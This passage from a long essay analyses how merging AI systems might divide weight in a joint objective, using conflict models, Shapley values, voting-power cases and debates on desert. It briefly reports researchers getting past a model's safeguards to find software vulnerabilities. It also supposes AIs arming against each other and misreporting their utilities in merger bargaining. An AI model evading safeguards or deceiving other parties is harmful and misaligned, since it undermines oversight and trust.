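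The final formula doesn't include the sizes of the two stocks. If X and Y were equally productive, with 16 units for X and 8 for Y, each would put 6 into arms and get half of the pool, although X would have made 10 of its 12 units. Poorer contenders have a reason to put relatively more into the fight, so they often gain ground on richer ones. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this tendency its name and used it to explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

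Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the link between low productivity and power fits much of history, since kings, lords and knights owed their living standards to coercion. This is suggestive, but rulers also differed from their subjects in many other ways. In 2007 the two economists knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victories, and the one-third result depends on that relationship.

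### When the productive party does better

The result assumes that X's skill at production doesn't help it fight. It also assumes that both parties care only about expected amounts, that their outputs simply add up, and that neither runs out of resources to turn into arms. Relaxing the last assumption changes the outcome a good deal. In the table, X is still four times as productive and Y still has 12 units.

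| X's resources | X's share if property is secure | X's share if arms decide |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 33% |
| 15 | 83% | 33% |
| 24 | 89% | 42% |
| 36 | 92% | 50% |
| 96 | 97% | 67% |

Once X has more than 15 units, Y puts everything it has into arms and would arm more if it could. From then on, X's share of the pool grows with its wealth. But with three times Y's resources X still gets only half of the pool, and with eight times it gets two thirds. Y produces nothing in any of these rows except the first.

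Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that if the parties dislike risk or their inputs complement each other, a party's chance of winning rises with its resources even when neither has run out. They still describe the less productive side's advantage as quite robust, and say that it holds for a wide class of ways in which arms could decide a conflict.

The result also depends on how decisive arms are. In a common version of the model, each side's chance of winning depends on its arms raised to a power m, so a lead in arms is worth more when m is higher. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. A party that is more productive but no richer does worse as conflict becomes more decisive, as long as its rival has resources to spare. X gets 39% if m is ½ but 33% if m is 1, because its rival gives up less output to arm, and this advantage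 matters more when m is higher.

In these versions of the model, each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their arms, so a party with no arms loses everything to a rival with any, and both have to arm. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a version in which the chances depend on the difference between the two sides' arms. An unarmed party then keeps some chance of winning, so specialising in production is less risky.

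### Settling without fighting

Parties that expect to merge may still arm, and how much they arm depends on the rule for dividing the gains. Scott Alexander suggests that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI divide things according to their odds of winning a war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that two sides expecting a settlement on those terms arm exactly as much as if they expected a war.

Suppose two equally productive AIs each have 12 units. Whatever they don't use for arms goes into a pool, and a war would destroy half of it. If they avoid war by splitting the pool according to their odds of winning, each uses 6 units for arms and receives 6. They could instead give each AI what it would expect from a war plus half of what peace saves, which is the Shapley value for two parties with war as the fallback. Half of the pool then doesn't depend on arms, so each AI uses 4 units for arms and receives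 8. Without arms, each would receive 12.

Shapley-style rules have a modest advantage even where power matters, because they can reduce the reward for weapons, though they don't remove it. The advantage disappears if a war would destroy nothing, because there is then no surplus to split.

### Votes and voting power

Many institutions give more votes to members that are larger or pay more, which resembles weighting by contribution. But a member's share of the votes can differ widely from its share of the power. The classic example is the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC), which began work in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission, the community's executive body, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

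Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. It would have mattered only if the other five members' votes in favor came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a measure that captures this. They treated a vote as a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a proposal and 0 if it can't, and calculated the Shapley value. A member's index is the proportion of orders of arrival in which it brings the winning vote. In the EEC Council, Luxembourg's arrival never matters. Among the other five members, Belgium brings the winning vote only when it arrives fourth, after the Netherlands and two of the three large members, which happens in 15% of the orders.

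The Treaty of Rome, which created the EEC, also laid down how much of the budget each member paid, so we can compare all three quantities:

| Member | Budget | Votes | Power over Commission proposals | Power over other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 28% | 23.5% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 7.9% | 11.8% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.2% | 5.9% | 0% | 1.7% |

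The last column covers decisions that didn't start with the Commission. These needed 12 votes from at least four members, so Luxembourg could matter as the fourth member if France, Germany and Italy agreed and the other two didn't. Some matters needed unanimity, which gave all six members an index of one sixth. Luxembourg's power therefore ranged from nothing to equality with Germany, while its budget contribution stayed at 0.2%.

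When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, Luxembourg got 2 of the 58 votes, and Commission proposals needed 41 to pass. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its power index rose from 0 to about 1%.

A weight in a merged objective can have no effect on the outcome, just as a vote can. The thumbtack AI had a weight of 0.4, but the successor made only paperclips. If two AIs agreed on weights in proportion to their contributions, the smaller contributor could end up with no influence, like Luxembourg.

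### Vetoes and caps

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) ties votes to contributions more explicitly. Each member pays in a quota, which governments negotiate, guided by a formula based mainly on the size and openness of the economy. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the IMF's own unit of account, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up about 5.5% of the total but nearly all the votes of a tiny member such as Tuvalu.

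The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the most important ones, including any change in quotas, need 85%, so only the United States can block them alone. In 1978, when the American share had fallen to about a fifth, members raised the highest threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the veto. The veto also slows down changes in the weights. Members agreed in 2010 to move quotas towards emerging economies, but this took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had approved it.

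The Shapley-Shubik index barely reflects any of this. If we treat the other members as a crowd of very small voters, the United States has an index of about 20% under simple majority and about 18% under the 85% rule. The 85% rule makes blocking easier for everyone, since any group with more than 15% can do it, and the index counts all those groups. The index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome when members arrive in a random order, and leaves out the advantage of being able to block a decision without allies, which seems to be what the veto was for.

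Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, tried to limit the power of its largest contributor. Under its 1971 agreement, each member's investment share followed its use of the satellites, and its governor cast votes in proportion to that share. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors split any excess equally. The cap mattered because the American member, Comsat, had started with about 61% of the investment in 1964.

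A party capped at 40% of the votes can still veto important decisions if they need a two-thirds majority. Intelsat therefore also let a decision pass if all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their investment shares. A merger could copy this rule fairly easily if its members kept a council to supervise the successor. The rule would be harder to write into a single weighted sum, which has no equivalent of counting how many members agree.

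### Two cases from 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's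 "recklessness" in its response to the concerns.

The department lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, along with staff and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, so not all of them were made in exchange for lifting the controls. But the episode resembles the model in which a regulator produces nothing and still receives part of the output.

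It also affected firms that the order didn't name. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of June 2 disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. If the models were dangerous, a Shapley calculation that counted the harm avoided would credit the government for stopping them.

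Power to block also has limits. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. As in the glove game, blocking one supplier gives a government little leverage if customers can go to another. Lasting leverage requires control over all the suppliers, and OpenAI's compliance suggests that Washington was getting closer to that.

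Anthropic's share structure deliberately separates contribution from power. When the company went public in November, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion in total. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these shares and the others of the same class together carry 49.9% of the general vote. A single share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders and has no claim on profits, carries the other 50.1%.

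Under a simple majority, the founders' share has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1 and everybody else has 0. The public's votes count only if most of the founders can't agree, and the founders' share is then split the same way as the public's votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also holds a share with no claim on profits, elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

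The largest suppliers have even fewer votes than the public. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no general vote. Seven companies, most of which sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, paid another $26 billion for the same kind of shares. The suppliers' contracts do give them some rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing.

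The founders built the company, so this isn't a case of idle rulers living off productive subjects. Investors also knew the terms and bought anyway because they wanted a share of the profits. They accepted having no weight in the company's decisions, which the founders control through a special share that pays no profits. Merging AIs could make the same trade only if some of them cared about a resource they could take away and use themselves. For example, an AI that wants the universe to contain thumbtacks would accept dividends in place of weight only if it could spend them on thumbtacks.

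### When the same chips do both

X did badly in the first example because every unit of resources had to go into either arms or production, and Y gave up little by choosing arms. This division may be much less sharp for AI systems. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The same chips could also switch from running a coding assistant to running an attack within a day.

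Suppose X and Y could instantly switch all their chips to conflict. Neither would need to take any out of production in advance, so each side's arms would be its whole stock. With 12 units each, X and Y would be equally powerful, and X would get half of the pool instead of a third. X's contribution would still be 80%, because it makes four times as much from each chip as Y.

The last part of the gap between X's share of output and its share of power closes only if whatever makes X more productive also makes it better at fighting. If X's software were four times as effective in both uses, X would have 80% of the power as well as 80% of the output, and weights based on either would be the same. This seems plausible for general skills such as programming, but less so for an AI whose advantage lies in designing drugs or running power plants.

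Quick switching matters as much as skill. If X were four times as good at both but the two sides still had to set arms aside in advance, Y would put everything into arms and X would get only 55%. The match between power and contribution also requires arms to be exactly as decisive as the simplest model assumes. If each side's chances depended on the square of its arms, an 80-20 advantage in resources would become 94-6 in power, and the stronger party would get more than it contributed.

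## Can the compute and other resources a party brings stand in for its contribution?

Shapley values can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what every possible group of parties would have achieved. A tempting alternative is an input-proportional rule, which gives each party a share of the weight or the gains equal to its share of the resources, the way shareholders divide dividends. For merging AIs, the obvious resource to count is compute, the processing power of their chips. An auditor can count the chips or estimate their number from a data center's electricity use.

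### Compute and know-how

Suppose one AI brings 100 units of compute, another brings 100 units of know-how, and the merged system's output is the square root of the product of the two, which is 100. Neither can produce anything alone. A rule that counts only compute gives the first AI everything, while the Shapley value gives each AI 50. If the first AI quadruples its compute, output doubles to 200 and the Shapley split stays equal, so half of the gain goes to the second AI, which did not supply the extra compute.

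If a second compute supplier, identical to the first, joins them, output rises to 141. The know-how owner can now work with either supplier, so its Shapley value rises from 50 to 80. The first supplier's value falls from 50 to 30, although it brings the same resources as before.

| Parties | Output | Paid to the first compute supplier if only compute counts | If each input earns its marginal product | Under the Shapley value |
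|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 compute, 100 know-how | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 compute, 100 know-how | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Two suppliers with 100 compute each, 100 know-how | 141 | 71 | 35 | 30 |

Dividing shares in proportion to inputs doesn't work even if know-how is counted, because know-how and compute have no common unit. If one party brings 100 units of compute and another brings 100 units of know-how, each gets half. If we measured know-how in units a tenth of the size, its owner would bring 1,000 units and get 91%. The proportional rule agrees with the Shapley value when all the parties bring the same input and output is proportional to the total. But if two parties bring compute and output grows only as the square root of the total, the party with a quarter of the compute has a Shapley value of 32% of the output.

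Setting shares by compute alone also changes what the parties bring. Suppose two AIs have 100 units of money each, and each unit buys one unit of either compute or know-how. Output is highest, at 100, if they spend half of their combined money on compute and half on know-how. If each AI's share of the output equals its share of the compute, each does best by spending 75 on compute, and output falls to 87. Ten AIs with the same 200 units between them would spend a total of 190 on compute, and output would fall to 44.

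### Paying each input its marginal product

Prices could provide the missing common unit. In standard economic theory, the price of an input should equal its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit with the other inputs held fixed. In the original merger, one more unit of compute adds about half a unit of output, and so does one more unit of know-how. At that rate the two owners get 50 each, which together equals the total output. After the first AI quadruples its compute, the marginal product of compute falls to a quarter and that of know-how rises to 1, and the payments still add up to the total output.

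This follows from Euler's theorem. Under constant returns to scale, raising every input by 1% raises output by 1%. We can also calculate that increase by multiplying 1% of each input by its marginal product and adding the results. So the full amounts of the inputs, each multiplied by its marginal product, add up to the whole output.

Without constant returns, the payments don't add up to the output. If output were the product of the two inputs divided by 100, the original merger would still produce 100, but doubling both inputs would quadruple output. Each owner would then be paid a marginal product of 100, for a total of 200. If doubling both inputs raised output by only 41%, each would be paid 25, leaving half of the output undistributed. The Shapley value is 50 each in both cases, as it is under constant returns.

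Ostroy and Song (2025), in *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler's Theorem in Games*, add a second condition, that output must be a smooth function of the inputs, so that adding one unit raises output as much as removing one lowers it. Gloves violate this condition because, with equal numbers of left and right gloves, an extra left glove adds nothing but removing one reduces output by a whole pair. Ostroy and Song describe the Shapley value as a redefinition of marginal product for cases where whole individuals join rather than tiny units.

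### Large markets

The difference between marginal products and Shapley values shrinks as the number of parties grows. In the last row of the table, the first compute supplier gets 30.5 under the Shapley value and 35.4 under marginal products. If we keep two compute suppliers for every know-how owner but double both groups, each compute supplier's Shapley value rises to 31.9. If we triple both groups, it is 32.6, and it approaches 35.4 as the groups grow.

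Hart (1994) explains why in *Value Equivalence Theorems*. When millions of parties arrive in random order, those already present almost always have the same proportions of chips and know-how as the whole crowd. Under constant returns, a newcomer adds as much to this smaller group as it would to the whole crowd. Its average contribution over all orders is therefore its marginal product, which is also the market price of what it brings.

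The same holds when the parties have no common currency. Aumann (1975), in *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that in a market with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect prices, Shapley's procedure gives the same outcomes as competitive trade. Each trader there ends up with the best bundle it can buy by selling what it owns. So if AIs merged in a very large group and set their weights by contribution, each would end up about where trade would have left it. The weights would follow existing holdings, valued at market prices. If every party's utility were the logarithm of what it spends, its weight would be exactly its share of total wealth.

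The theorem has limits, some of which matter a good deal for mergers:

- When output isn't a smooth function of who takes part, every Shapley outcome is still a competitive one, but some competitive outcomes aren't Shapley outcomes. With equal numbers of left and right gloves, any division of a pair's value is competitive, and the Shapley value picks the equal one.
- Harsanyi's solution, which gave more sensible answers than Shapley's procedure in the disputed three-party games, doesn't always match the market. Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell constructed a large market with a single competitive outcome that Harsanyi's solution misses.
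- Each party must be replaceable. Hart's earlier survey reports a theorem by Myrna Wooders and William Zame, in which the Shapley division is almost stable against groups leaving as long as every party has enough close substitutes.

The equivalence is a better guide to a merger of a million small agents than to a merger of a few large ones. Two superintelligences dividing the universe, for example, have no substitutes. Aumann warned in 1964, in a passage reproduced in HET Website's *Atoms Revisited*, that in many real markets "the competition is far from perfect". When only a few large agents merge, know-how owners and compute suppliers can hold out for better terms from one another, and the Shapley value reflects this.

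### Weights that keep everyone where they are

Some models of climate policy, including the RICE model by William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, use such weights. They divide the world into regions and look for the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the regions' utilities. The weights come from a theorem that Takashi Negishi published in 1960: any competitive outcome maximises some weighted sum of the traders' utilities, and each trader's weight is the inverse of what one more dollar is worth to it. An extra dollar is worth less to the rich, so they get larger weights.

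Suppose two regions have equal populations, the average person consumes $50,000 a year in one and $5,000 in the other, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. With equal weights, the model's optimal policy would move money from the rich region to the poor one until average consumption was $27,500 in both. A dollar of climate damage would also count ten times as much if it fell on the poor region. Negishi weights of 10 to 1 in favor of the rich region cancel both effects, so the optimal policy includes no transfer and a dollar of damage counts the same in both regions.

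The economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised this practice in 2011, pointing out that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions and that most people who use the models' results have never heard of the weights. Modellers who use them reply that they are describing the world, not endorsing it. Without the weights, a climate model would mainly recommend an enormous transfer of income that no government is considering, and would give little guidance on how much to cut emissions.

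This defence is reasonable for a forecasting tool but not for a merged objective, because a successor acts on its weights. If it keeps the existing distribution, it does so by choice, for as long as it runs. A better argument for the parties to a merger is that nobody with large holdings would agree to less than it could get by trading. That explains why they would accept such weights, but it doesn't show whether they deserved their holdings.

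### Chips and algorithms

A compute rule gives no weight to anything except compute, so its accuracy depends on how much the other inputs matter. In AI development they matter a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for research. His colleague Sam McCandlish wrote that better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

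In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They estimated that improvements in algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability level to about a sixth each year.

Suppose two AIs have 100 chips each, and A's algorithms are a year ahead of B's. If output is proportional to chips times efficiency, A can produce 600 alone and B can produce 100. After a merger, all 200 chips run A's algorithms and produce 1,200. The Shapley value gives A 850 and B 350, a 71-29 split. Splitting by compute would give each half. Splitting in proportion to what each could produce alone would give A 86%, which is too much, because B's chips produce six times as much when they run A's algorithms.

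This example also lacks the constant returns to scale under which, by Euler's theorem, marginal products add up to total output. An algorithm can run on any number of chips at once, so doubling both the chips and the efficiency of the algorithm quadruples output. If every chip earned its marginal product of 6, the chips would take all 1,200 units and leave nothing for the algorithm. The compute rule has the same effect, since it gives chips all the credit and know-how none.

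Know-how is also easier to copy than chips. With two laggards like B, A would get 1,100 of the 1,800 units and each laggard 350. If one laggard copied A's algorithms before the merger, A and the copier would get 683 each and the other laggard 433. Lee and colleagues' remedy for copied data, which leaves out orders in which the copy arrives before the original, would raise A's share only to 767. The copier would still get 600, because it can now produce that much alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which gives companies like these an obvious reason to copy. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI asks whether such companies can compete through talent and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

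The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI warns in another analysis that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the measured progress may come from better data. The Shapley split is fairly robust to this uncertainty. If A's lead were only twofold, A would get 63% instead of 71%. A would never get more than 75%, however large its lead, because B still owns half of the chips.

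The bigger problem is that compute and algorithms are hard to separate, because many algorithmic improvements bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network runs on each input. The design might improve efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. The same idea would then be worth very little to a merger without a big cluster.

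### Who gets credit for faster research?

A dispute about Anthropic shows how much an estimate of contribution can depend on the method. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by AIs. The exponents add up to 1, so there are constant returns, and the exponents are also the shares that labour and compute would receive if each earned its marginal product. The formula comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and it fits a guess by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive (3.5 to the power of 0.55 is 2). If one party supplied all the labour and another all the compute, the Shapley value would give them half each, whatever the exponents were.

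According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. But faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes it worthwhile to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute separately lowers AI's share to below 50%.

Parties can disagree about AI's contribution because its size depends on whether we count labour or compute first. Suppose AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its compute, and progress goes twice as fast. Doubling the labour alone would have made progress 46% faster, so AI's labour accounts for 46 points of the 100-point gain if we count it first. If we count it last, it accounts for 63 points, because it then has twice the compute to work with. The Shapley value averages the two and gives AI 55%. None of these figures is a mistake, and two parties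 negotiating over weights would each prefer a different one.

Counting compute is not simple either. Denain and Wu point out that before the final training run, companies also spend compute on experiments, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. A party whose algorithms came out of those experiments could reasonably ask for that compute to be counted. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in trying to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work, and note that the simplest one is to count everything. In a merger, parties would instead be tempted to relabel idle or irrelevant chips as part of their contribution.

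The weights under a rule based on spending would depend on the signing date too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. At those rates, the ratio between the two companies' weights would shift by a third in Anthropic's favour every year, so each would care a lot about when to sign.

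### Estimating Shapley values

If proxies are unreliable, the parties could try to estimate the Shapley value itself, but the computation grows quickly because each extra party doubles the number of coalitions. Ten agents can form 1,024 coalitions, and 20 can form over a million (Kempinski and Kachman 2025, *InfluenceNet*).

The usual approach is to average what each party adds over a random sample of arrival orders, rather than all of them. In the energy merger, C adds 2 units in half of the orders and nothing in the rest, so a single random order gives a poor estimate of its value of 1. The typical error is about 0.1 after 100 random orders and about 0.01 after 10,000. In general, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many orders.

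Researchers have found several ways to speed this up:

- Kempinski and Kachman trained neural networks on 200,000 simulated voting games, with sampled estimates as the answers to learn from. The trained network then predicts the values for a new game directly, with small average errors in games of up to 50 agents.
- Lee and colleagues' method for copied data permits only some orders, and it is hard to draw one of those from scratch. Their sampler starts with one permitted order and repeatedly considers swapping two neighbours in it. They tested it on image data.
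- Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used Shapley credit to train teams of agents. In one experiment, in which predators chased prey, a version of the method that drew a single sample at a time was enough for training.

A later paper by Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, valued the members of groups of language models that answer questions together. It used people's votes between pairs of models to decide which models should tend to arrive earlier. Such votes can be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so the method makes some orders less likely instead of forbidding them. The valuations changed substantially with the importance the evaluator gave to the votes. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a range of valuations, because no later test can settle how much importance is correct. But parties to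 a merger need one set of weights, so they would have to bargain over how much importance to give the votes.

Sampling doesn't address the main difficulty in most mergers, which is finding out what each coalition is worth. Three parties have only eight coalitions and five have 32, so the sums are easy. A data buyer can retrain a small model without one supplier's data and measure how much worse it gets, and an evaluator can run a group of language models with one member removed. But nobody can test how the next thousand years would go with A and B merged and C left out, so each coalition's worth has to be forecast. Small errors in a forecast can matter a lot for small parties. In the energy merger, if the parties thought A and B could secure 11.5 units together instead of 10, C's Shapley value would fall from 1 to 0.5.

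### What each party can prove

The party best placed to make such a forecast is usually the one that gains from distorting it. If A and B merge without C, A gets 6 of the 10 units. If A persuades B that A could secure 6 alone instead of 4, A gets 7. A party gains half a unit for each unit of exaggeration that the other believes.

Ostroy and Song connect this to Euler's theorem. Everyone has a reason to report their utility truthfully when each individual receives its full marginal contribution and these payments add up to the total produced. Large populations usually meet this condition, but small ones often don't. Two parties meet it only if they have nothing to gain from cooperating, so any two AIs that would gain from merging also have a reason to misreport their utilities to each other.

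Claims about compute are the easiest to check, but outsiders still misestimate how much developers use. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) because OpenAI had disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, but it was less certain about Anthropic's total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and give independent evaluators internal access.

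Capability is harder to measure than compute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. With know-how, unlike chips, proving you have it can mean giving it away. A buyer can't judge a secret algorithm without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. METR faced this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to internal evidence and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

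Merging AIs could use an evaluator of this kind, which would inspect both sides and report only a number. They would have to trust it, since they couldn't check its reasons. Even full access might not be enough to determine what each side contributed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. So a party that wanted to report its contribution honestly might not know what it was.

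## Does contributing more make an agent deserve more weight?

Suppose the parties to a merger could measure their contributions perfectly. They would still need a reason to give more weight to whoever contributed more, and the usual reason is desert. In the philosophers' sense, you deserve something if you have a claim to it because of what you have done or what you are like, and not because you need it, agreed on it or hold legal title to it. An argument from desert to weights needs three premises:

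1. Agents deserve rewards for what they contribute.
2. An agent's marginal contribution measures what it has contributed.
3. Weight in a merged objective is a fitting reward.

Economists and philosophers have argued for over a century about whether people deserve pay in proportion to what they contribute, and much of that argument also applies to merging AI objectives.

### Do contributors deserve a reward?

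The economist John Bates Clark gave the classic answer in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1908, first published 1899). He argued that competition without friction would give every worker and every owner of capital the wealth they create. Fiorito and Vatiero explain that Clark saw something ethical in this, because under perfect competition a factor's marginal product measured its contribution to society.

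*Spreading the Wealth Around* (Mankiw, 2010) revived the idea as the "Just Deserts Theory". Mankiw argues from what people already seem to think. Few people resent the money that Steven Spielberg or J. K. Rowling made, but many resent a chief executive who packs the board with cronies, or a banker whose firm survived on a government bailout. In *Defending the One Percent* (2013), Mankiw imagines an equal society in which an entrepreneur invents something everybody wants to buy. Every sale leaves both sides better off, and the entrepreneur ends up far richer than everyone else.

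Mankiw also attacks the main alternative, utilitarianism, the view that policy should maximise the sum of everyone's utility. Taller people tend to earn more, and they can't change their height to avoid a tax, so a utilitarian government should tax them more. Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that a tall American earning $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more than a short one with the same income. Most people find this absurd. But someone can reject a height tax without believing in desert, because many other views about justice also oppose it.

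The philosopher David Miller holds that people deserve economic rewards for providing goods and services that others want. Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, thinks this is nearly right but leaves out merit. Suppose a brilliant chief executive's company fails because of unforeseeable events, while a terrible one's company thrives by luck. Mulligan says the brilliant one deserves the higher salary. If he is right, an AI that happened to hold the right chips when their price rose would deserve less than its contribution suggests.

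John Rawls made the best-known objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that nobody deserves the talents or family they were born with, so it is hard to see how anyone could deserve the extra income they bring. The economist Robert Solow makes a similar point against Mankiw in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*. Solow accepts that being born gorgeous, smart or tall raises the market value of what you produce, but denies that it makes you deserve more.

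Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the things that make us deserving needn't themselves be deserved "all the way down". If they had to be, nobody could deserve anything, because every chain of reasons ends in something we didn't earn. This seems right, and if so, an AI isn't barred from deserving something just because its abilities all come from training it didn't choose.

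However, the reply doesn't show that every unearned advantage supports a claim. Mulligan thinks people can deserve things because of talent that comes from good genes, but that inheritances are undeserved and the state should confiscate them. If a developer gave an AI both clever algorithms and a big data center, the AI would, on this view, have a better claim to what it earned with the algorithms than to what it earned with the data center.

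Nozick also gives the case for desert less support than Mankiw suggests. He thought that people were entitled to whatever they got through fair acquisition, voluntary exchange or gift, whether or not they deserved it. He would have no objection if a large AI and a small one freely agreed on equal weights, but someone who thought weights should follow desert would object.

### Can we separate the parts of a joint product?

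Amartya Sen criticized the measurement of contribution in a 1982 review of a book by the development economist Peter Bauer. According to the blog Doug's Tax Appeal (2016), Sen accepts that people who worked entirely alone might deserve what they made. But almost all production is joint. In the passages that Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) quotes, Sen says that marginal products help us decide where to use additional resources but don't show which resource "produced" how much. He adds that an Indian barber may produce at least as much as a British one and still earn much less.

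An example from the philosopher Robert Northcott shows what a defender of the Shapley value can say. One bag of green fertilizer makes a plant grow 2 inches, one bag of blue makes it grow 4, and both together make it grow 14. Nobody can point to the inches that came from the green bag. But we know how tall the plant would be with either, both or neither, and this is all the Shapley value needs. Green gets 6 inches and blue gets 8. (The plant would lose 10 inches without green and 12 without blue, which is the over-payment that comes from treating everyone as the last to join.)

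Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, defends marginal product against Sen in a similar way. A worker whose marginal product is one chair may not have built any particular chair, but can still have made a difference of one chair. Behrle's own objection is that the size of this difference depends mostly on other people. In Behrle's example, a hundred workers build a house that multiplies whatever they put in it by a hundred, and the house would go up even if any one of them were absent. Then 99 workers bring one bushel of wheat each and the last brings ten, so they end up with 10,900 bushels. The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 of those bushels.

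The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels and everyone else's is 100. (This ratio is plausible. Behrle points out in *You Didn't Earn That* that many American professionals earn around ten times as much as fast food workers.) The marginal products add up to exactly 10,900 bushels, so the accounts balance, but the payments include nothing for building the house, because no individual made a difference to that. Behrle suggests that about half the credit for each worker's marginal product should go to the builders as a group. If they split that half equally, the most productive worker gets 554.5 bushels and the others get 104.5.

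The Shapley value does include credit for the house. Behrle doesn't say how many workers it takes to build it, so suppose any 50 can. Whoever arrives fiftieth then gets the credit for multiplying all the wheat so far, and each worker is equally likely to be fiftieth.

| | Most productive worker | Each other worker |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal product | 1,000 | 100 |
| Behrle's suggestion, with the builders' half split equally | 554.5 | 104.5 |
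| Shapley value if 50 workers can build the house | 563 | 104 |
| Shapley value if it takes 99 | 127 | 109 |

With 50 builders, the Shapley value almost exactly matches the division that Behrle's reasoning suggests. So the objection is good against marginal product but much weaker against Shapley values.

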